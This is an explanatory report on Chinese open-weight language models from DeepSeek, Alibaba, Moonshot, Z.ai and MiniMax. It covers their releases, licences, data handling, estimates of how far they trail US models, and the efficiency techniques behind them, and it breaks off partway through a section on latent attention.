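# Chinese open-weight language models: performance, cost and policy responses

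## Open-weight models and the Chinese companies that publish them

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained numerical parameters for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run or change the model. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. These companies charge less for access than the leading American developers do, and American firms now build products on their models, although the models' scores trail those of the leading American models by some months. The US government restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and officials have also proposed or adopted limits on the models.

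### Weights, tokens and chips

A large language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. The largest models have trillions of these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. In training, an algorithm runs vast amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers also charge by the token.

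Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer trains each version once but pays for inference every time someone sends a question, so a popular model ties up hardware for as long as people use it.

Both jobs run on AI chips, mostly graphics processors from the American company Nvidia, which do many multiplications in parallel. The weights also have to fit in the chips' memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes, so an operator has to spread it over many chips. Many large models are mixtures of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Developers of these models quote both the total number of parameters and the smaller number of "active" parameters that process any one token.

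### Open, closed and in between

The makers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, keep the weights on private servers, so users never hold a copy. People use these models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

An open-weight release includes the model's weights but usually not the data and code used to train it. Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open-source OLMo models, says in the lecture *Open Language Models* that a model is fully open-source only if the developer publishes those too. Nvidia's Nemotron models are an intermediate case, because Nvidia releases much of the data behind them but not all. The Chinese models are at the weights-only end, though their makers and the press often call them open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable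 open releases with the standard definition of open-source AI and found that none met the definition's requirement on training data.

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run and test it but cannot fully trace what went into it. Each model also comes with a licence. DeepSeek has used the permissive MIT licence and Alibaba the similar Apache 2.0, while Moonshot and Z.ai have recently added conditions for large commercial users to theirs.

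### The five companies and their releases

DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, publishes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, calls its models and chatbot Kimi. Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026), and its models are called GLM. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters in July 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

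The dates and sizes below come from Lambert's timeline and the developers' announcements, chiefly DeepSeek (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Those for the summer of 2026 also come from press reports.

| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 family |
| June 2025 | MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 |
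| July 2025 | Moonshot; Z.ai | Kimi K2; GLM-4.5 |
| February 2026 | Z.ai; Alibaba | GLM-5; Qwen3.5 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 preview: V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) and V4-Flash (284 billion, 13 billion active) |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek; Z.ai | official V4 Pro; GLM-5.3 |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

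These include both new models and reworked versions of old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the initial pass over text, which let Moonshot launch it three months after K3. A company can also launch a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, promised the weights by 4 November, and had released them by 5 November, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

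Chinese companies were not the first to publish open-weight models. Lambert's list of key open-weight models has four entries for 2023, all from Meta or the French company Mistral. Nine of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The comparable American models are closed. When K3.1 Pro appeared, the leading ones were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The software developer Simon Willison compared K3.1 Pro with all four (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

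### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Published weights can end up in use far from the company that developed them. The best documented case involves Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, and Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool.

Moonshot AI publishes its models simply by posting them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* offers the weights, a licence, and a few lines of code that load the model or start a server for it. Moonshot released K2.5 the same way, so Cursor could consider it alongside other candidates. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains that Cursor measured how well each candidate predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase, what it knew about coding, and how well it kept track of state. Cursor also considered how efficiently each would run. It chose K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters,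 of which 32 billion are active.

Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models and rents out the systems for running and further training them, so it did not need its own installation of the model.

Cursor then retrained K2.5 on a larger scale than the term "fine-tuning" usually implies. The team first continued the model's original kind of training on data that was mostly code, using Nvidia's B300 chips. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each programming task several times in a simulated Cursor session, and the training strengthened whatever had led to good solutions. This stage updated all of the model's parameters, so the resulting weights differ from those Moonshot published. To check that more training in the first stage would improve results in the second, the team ran small trials on another Chinese model, from Alibaba's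 Qwen family.

Cursor named the product Composer 2 and did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement. It confirmed that the model was built on Kimi after users found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base model. In a statement on 20 March 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and described the arrangement with Fireworks as an authorised commercial partnership.

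Robinson's figure comes from Cursor itself, and a share of computation is a poor measure of how much of the product's ability comes from Moonshot. Without K2.5, Cursor would have had to find another base model or train one from scratch. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* argues instead that the advantage now lies in controlling the later training, but Fireworks sells the infrastructure for that training.

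Composer 2 is a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying or further training another. Searching Hugging Face for "deepseek-r1" brings up more than a thousand derivatives, and Chinese models are the base for 63% of newly fine-tuned models on the site, according to the law professor Théodore Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*. Some licences, such as Meta's for Llama 4, require a derivative's name to show its parentage, according to Lambert, but permissive licences such as MIT do not. Curious users uncovered the origin of Cursor's model.

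Other American companies sell the models under their original names. Databricks, a data and cloud software firm, offers Kimi models on its platform. Databricks' terms forbid customers from using the models to build competing AI systems or from removing Moonshot's notices. Customers who use a model through a host therefore have to check both the host's conditions and the developer's.

### Whose servers receive the data

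Using a Chinese developer's own app is different, because anything a person types into DeepSeek's chatbot goes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy, last updated in February, that it directly collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It also collects IP addresses and device identifiers, and it lists training its models among the uses of what people type. Christakis points out that there is no European subsidiary in between, so a European user's text goes straight to servers in China.

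A Singapore company runs Z.ai's service and generally processes users' data in Singapore, but may transfer it to affiliates elsewhere, according to Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025). Moonshot AI stores kimi.com users' data in mainland China, according to its help page *Data Usage and Sharing*, and may train on their conversations after removing identifying details, unless they ask customer support to opt out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) lists the provider as Beijing Moonshot Technology and its affiliates.

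When an American company hosts the weights, users' text goes to that company. A programmer using Composer 2 sends text to Cursor and its host, and the text does not need to pass through Moonshot's servers. An organisation can go further and self-host, running the weights on machines it controls. Christakis concludes that self-hosting removes the cross-border flow of data, and with it the exposure to Chinese laws that can compel a company to disclose data.

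James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, is less comfortable, telling Scientific American that with models of uncertain provenance "we might not know if they phone home" with users' data. Weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection, so Christakis has the stronger argument on this narrow point. Landay's worry does apply to the software that comes with the weights. The loading instructions for K3.1 Pro turn on a setting that lets code from the download run on the user's machine, and Christakis reports a security firm's warning about the same setting for DeepSeek. A careful self-hoster would read that code or disconnect the machine from the internet. Neither precaution changes the behavior the model learned in training, which is stored in the weights.

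### Why the companies give weights away

The simplest reason to publish a model's weights is a shortage of chips. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company short of chips "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have already built. Other companies can then run the model and offer it to users. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to run K3 efficiently, which makes hosting the model easier.

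US export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks the resulting shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Meta, an American company under no such controls, also published the weights of its Llama models in 2023.

Reach and reputation probably explain much of the rest. A young company with less money than OpenAI or Google can become known worldwide if developers everywhere build on its model, and Moonshot's public congratulations to Cursor are consistent with that motive. Competition within China adds to the pressure. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), DeepSeek released the official V4 Pro to regain ground against fast-moving domestic competitors. Companies can also still earn income after publishing a model. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API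 access, and K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to have a separate agreement with the company.

The Chinese state encourages the release of open-weight models, at least in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". It is hard to tell from outside how far such statements shape a particular company's decision. Moonshot did not answer Scientific American's request for comment, and the commercial reasons Chan gives would be enough to explain K3's release without any instruction from Beijing.

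## How far behind the US frontier the models are

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese open-weight models about one to ten months behind the best American models. The shorter estimates come mostly from public tests and from indexes that give a lot of weight to everyday coding, while the longest come from tests whose questions developers cannot easily see in advance. The US government estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind, which is near the top of the range.

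### Points and months

One way to measure the gap is to compare scores on a single date. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a gap of 31 points. The 2.7% figure in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, is also a difference in scores.

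The other way to measure the gap is by the lag, which is the time since the frontier, meaning the best publicly available model, was at the follower's current level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

The gap in points and the lag in months can move differently because the leaders do not improve at a constant rate. Suppose the leading models gain five points a month. A model that is 20 points behind is then four months behind. If the leaders speed up to ten points a month and the follower stays 20 points behind, its lag soon falls to two months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about an earlier Moonshot model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that its lag in months was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

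New releases also affect the two measures differently. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the gap in points widened immediately. The lag, which is counted from Fable 5.1's release date, kept growing by one day each day, from 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December.

A gap like Stanford's 2.7% is hard to interpret without knowing the test, because closing it might take a few weeks on one test and most of a year on another.

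### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The government estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains, and published the results on 1 May.

The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. The software engineering benchmarks are SWE-Bench Verified, in which the model has to fix real bugs in public code, and PortBench, in which it rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond cover science up to doctoral level, and ARC-AGI-2 covers abstract reasoning. The remaining three are high-school mathematics contests.

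PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests. Their questions are not public, so developers should not have been able to train models on them. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks "semi-private" because some third parties may have seen them.

CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and set all the models to high reasoning effort. It checked that its installation worked by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

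| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
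| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| All | Estimated ability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI estimated V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks. Technical problems with the run left GPT-5.4 mini without an ARC-AGI-2 result.

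V4 falls behind mainly on three of the tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. It averages 41% on those, against 76% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the other six it averages 88%, against 92% for GPT-5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.6. Judged on those six alone, V4 would appear to have caught up with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months before V4.

DeepSeek's technical report does not include any of the three tests on which V4 did badly. Going by the scores DeepSeek published, CAISI wrote, V4 would be on a par with two models then about two months old, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. In CAISI's own tests, V4 was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

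But DeepSeek claims less in its written conclusions than its score charts suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, puts V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and estimates that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. So DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by a few months, less than the gap between two months and eight suggests.

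### From test scores to months

To summarise each model in one number, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance p that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

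If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results. It gave equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

Under this formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts ability into points so that 200 extra points triple the odds. GPT-5.5, at 1260, is 460 points above V4, at 800, so its odds on any given task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese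 model, uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the ratio about 14.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4's, but this doesn't mean it solves 12.5 times as many tasks. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. When V4's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 58%, and when V4's is 99%, GPT-5.5's is 99.9%. This is one reason the percentages in the table look closer together than the ability scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores of 79% and 46% give an odds ratio of only about 4.4. Benchmarks usually mix easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that both fail, which brings the models' average scores closer together.

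CAISI then plots the abilities of the best US and Chinese models against their release dates and fits a trend line for each country. The US line runs about eight months ahead. The statistical error in V4's score hardly affects this gap. If GPT-5 was at about V4's level, the US frontier climbed roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

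The bigger weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability across all five domains. V4 is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in abstract reasoning, so its single score depends heavily on which tests CAISI included and how it weighted them.

### The dispute over CAISI's choice of tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also pointed out that CAISI's chart shows US models widening their lead, while Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index shows a fairly steady gap.

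CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. DeepSeek chose which results to publish about its own product. CAISI's set of tests may still be unbalanced. Each domain has equal weight, so the single cyber test among the nine counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. V4's two weakest domains, cyber and abstract reasoning, are each measured by only one test. A company that mainly wants a model to fix bugs or do calculations could reasonably weight the results differently and find a smaller gap.

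Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. CAISI planned to publish a fuller description, but releasing the tasks would let developers train models on them.

Another concern is that a model that reasons at length could exhaust CAISI's token budget before it finishes. Each model had a budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The weighted count includes output in full and input at a discount. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it lists token budgets among the likely reasons.

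*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) shows how much such a limit can affect scores. It tested 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark whose published rules cap the number of messages. A task that hits the cap scores zero, even if the model has already passed some of its checkpoints. With enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed models in the study. CAISI's comparison is even-handed because it gave every model the same budget and agent software, but it doesn't show how V4 would have done with a larger budget.

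CAISI's July report found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months before it, and well below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left the prompt out. However, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to reduce refusals, so their scores may be a little higher than ordinary customers would get.

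GLM-5.2 did better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index than on CAISI's tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with earlier closed models on the index and found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI's choice of tests therefore nearly doubles the measured lag for this model.

### Estimates from outside government

Other researchers have mostly found shorter lags than CAISI did for V4. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 separate benchmarks, nine public and eight private. All three compare open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, but the recent results of the 17-benchmark analysis were nearly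 the same for Chinese models alone.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, nine benchmarks | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks models can complete | 4.4 months |
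| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

Raschka measures a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public. By this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the US frontier and Kimi K3 was 95. Counting from the start of sales instead would cut K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 52, because Moonshot sold access to the model for twelve days before releasing its weights. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, is about three months behind Kimi, so Chinese developers are not the only ones trailing the closed frontier.

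Epoch AI's average of four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. ECI scores have wide margins of error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of about 148 to 159. Epoch therefore recalculates all the scores many times from resampled data, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in ECI scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

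Epoch AI also compared all US models with all Chinese ones since 2023 and found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The longer period raises the average because no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release.

Mozilla's 4.4-month figure compares models by their time horizon, METR's term for the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data using a simplified version of METR's calculation. The time horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If the best closed model had a horizon of twelve hours, the best open one's would be about seven.

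Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report's estimate is close to Epoch's, though, and Mozilla also lists tasks on which closed models are clearly better.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement about the gap comes from the mix of tests used. Kimi K3 is a good example because many people measured it in the same few weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or serious mathematics.

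scaling01 then worked out K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, using a preliminary score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and those are K3's strengths. Epoch's index instead takes account of how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates good models from better ones. K3's score there suffered from its results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

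scaling01 considers Epoch's index the better measure of general ability and the Artificial Analysis one a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems a sensible way to read them. A firm choosing a coding assistant might care more about the shorter lag, while a government trying to judge the overall state of Chinese AI should probably look at the longer one.

The gap varies widely by type of work. Mozilla reported that K3 ranked first when developers judged website code without knowing which model had written it, and nearly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. In expert-graded professional work, it was 92 rating points behind Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and a similar lag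 in hacking tests.

Even tests of the same skill can give opposite results. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with inputs of up to a million tokens. But Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts scattered through an input of that length, on which Gemini scored 89% and V4 Pro 41%.

The lag in *How far behind are open models?* is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because developers of open-weight models either fail to remove public test questions from their training data or train their models to do well on those tests. Epoch also thinks they probably do this more than closed developers, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low as a result.

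Some of the difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often use an outside host to avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the model's scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could favour OpenAI's models. Closed developers also receive the semi-private ARC questions through their own services when someone tests their models. All three would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. CAISI avoided hosting problems by running V4 itself and still found a lag of about eight months, so hosting problems alone probably do not explain the long estimates.

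The counting method also raises the private figure. For each score threshold, the analysis measures the time from when a closed model first passes it to when an open-weight model does. A strong new open-weight model may pass several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. Kimi K2.5 was assigned a ten-month lag this way, even though it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

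Tests also differ in how much help they give the model. *NIBench* (2026) ran 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had a written procedure to follow, and by 0.291 when they did not. The top open-weight models in the study had 122 billion parameters or fewer, so the result might not hold for one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, it suggests that benchmarks with detailed instructions make some open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they would be on work without written steps.

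Mowshowitz pointed out that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. A comparison at equal token counts would probably favour the American models more. Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely about six.

These lags exclude models that have not been released to the public. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners had access from 7 April. scaling01 estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5, which was released to the public in June. By that estimate, the public frontier was about two months behind what Anthropic's partners had and more than three months behind what its staff had. Chinese developers may also hold back models, but outsiders cannot measure those.

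scaling01 also tried to estimate the gap looking forward, by asking when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level. The trend on Epoch's index pointed to March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when Moonshot released its weights in November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. The forecast could still be right on Epoch's index, which was less kind to Kimi K3.

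## How the models are built to need less computation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and their Chinese rivals reduce the computation and memory their models need by running only a small part of the model on each token, compressing what the model stores about the text so far, letting it skip most of a long text, and doing the arithmetic with fewer digits. Each method reduces accuracy somewhat or makes the model harder to build and run. These methods helped DeepSeek train V3 for a reported $5.576 million, although that figure covers only the final training run.

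### Mixtures of experts

The models are stacks of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the model's parameters, and in an ordinary, or dense, model every token uses all of those parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with a set of smaller, parallel ones, called experts, and a router in each layer picks the few that each token uses.

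DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three are mixtures of experts. In each of these layers, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a router scores 256 experts on how well they match a token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Another expert processes every token. The layer then adds up the outputs, weighting the eight chosen experts by their scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token.

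The amount of computation per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters. DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 405B and 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. V3 therefore needs about a tenth of Llama's computation per token, and less than the Qwen model, although V3 has about nine times as many parameters as Qwen.

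Several newer models use an even smaller share of their parameters. The numbers below for DeepSeek and Moonshot come from the companies' own documents, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and Kimi's model card for K3. The numbers for GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 come from a secondary source, Brain Drip. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives only the total number of parameters for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
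|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | no figure | no figure |

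V4-Pro has 61 layers, the same as V3. DeepSeek got the extra parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and making each expert 50% wider, according to a summary of *DeepSeek-V4*'s configuration.

The main drawback is that all the experts have to be loaded into memory, because the next token might need any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, a French model that needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. *LatentMoE* (2026) argues that developers should therefore judge these designs by accuracy per parameter as well as accuracy per operation.

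The trade can still be a good one for a single user. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics chip. A company serving many users at once needs far more hardware. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text with V3 had 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer.

When the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. During V3's training, this took about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek wrote software that sends one batch of data while the chips compute another, but the software occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. The network also limits how fast the finished model can generate text. Zhao and colleagues estimate a maximum of about 67 tokens per second on the network DeepSeek used, compared with a theoretical 1,200 on an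 Nvidia system that links 72 chips through much faster connections.

Later models deal with the same problem in other ways. For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into small groups so chips can start on one group while data for the next is still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional set-up. Moonshot halved the length of the vectors that K3 sends to its routed experts, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The company still recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips, according to its launch post, Kimi (2026).

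Routers can also overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens learns more, so the router selects it more often, while others get no tokens and stop learning. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. It lowers the adjustment after a training step in which the expert was overloaded and raises it after one in which the expert was underused. K3 has 896 routed experts per layer and uses 16 of them on each token. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that with this many experts, small fixed adjustments either overshoot or take too long, so Moonshot calculates the adjustment directly from each batch of scores.

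Mixtures of experts may also need more fresh data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more than dense models do when training repeats the same text. The largest model it tested had only 8.5 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in a model the size of K3.

### Latent attention

Attention needs a lot of computation when texts are long. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best. It does this in many separate "heads" in parallel. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system computes them once and keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

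V3 has 128 heads in each layer, and each head's key and value would normally have 128 numbers apiece. Storing a number in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so one token would need:

2 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 3,997,696 bytes, or about 4 MB

DeepSeek's alternative is multi-head latent attention. Each layer multiplies the token's data by a trained matrix that compresses it into a list of 512 numbers, which all the heads share. Other trained matrices turn this list back into keys and values when a head needs them. The layer also stores 64 numbers that carry the token's position, making 576 in all:

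576 × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB

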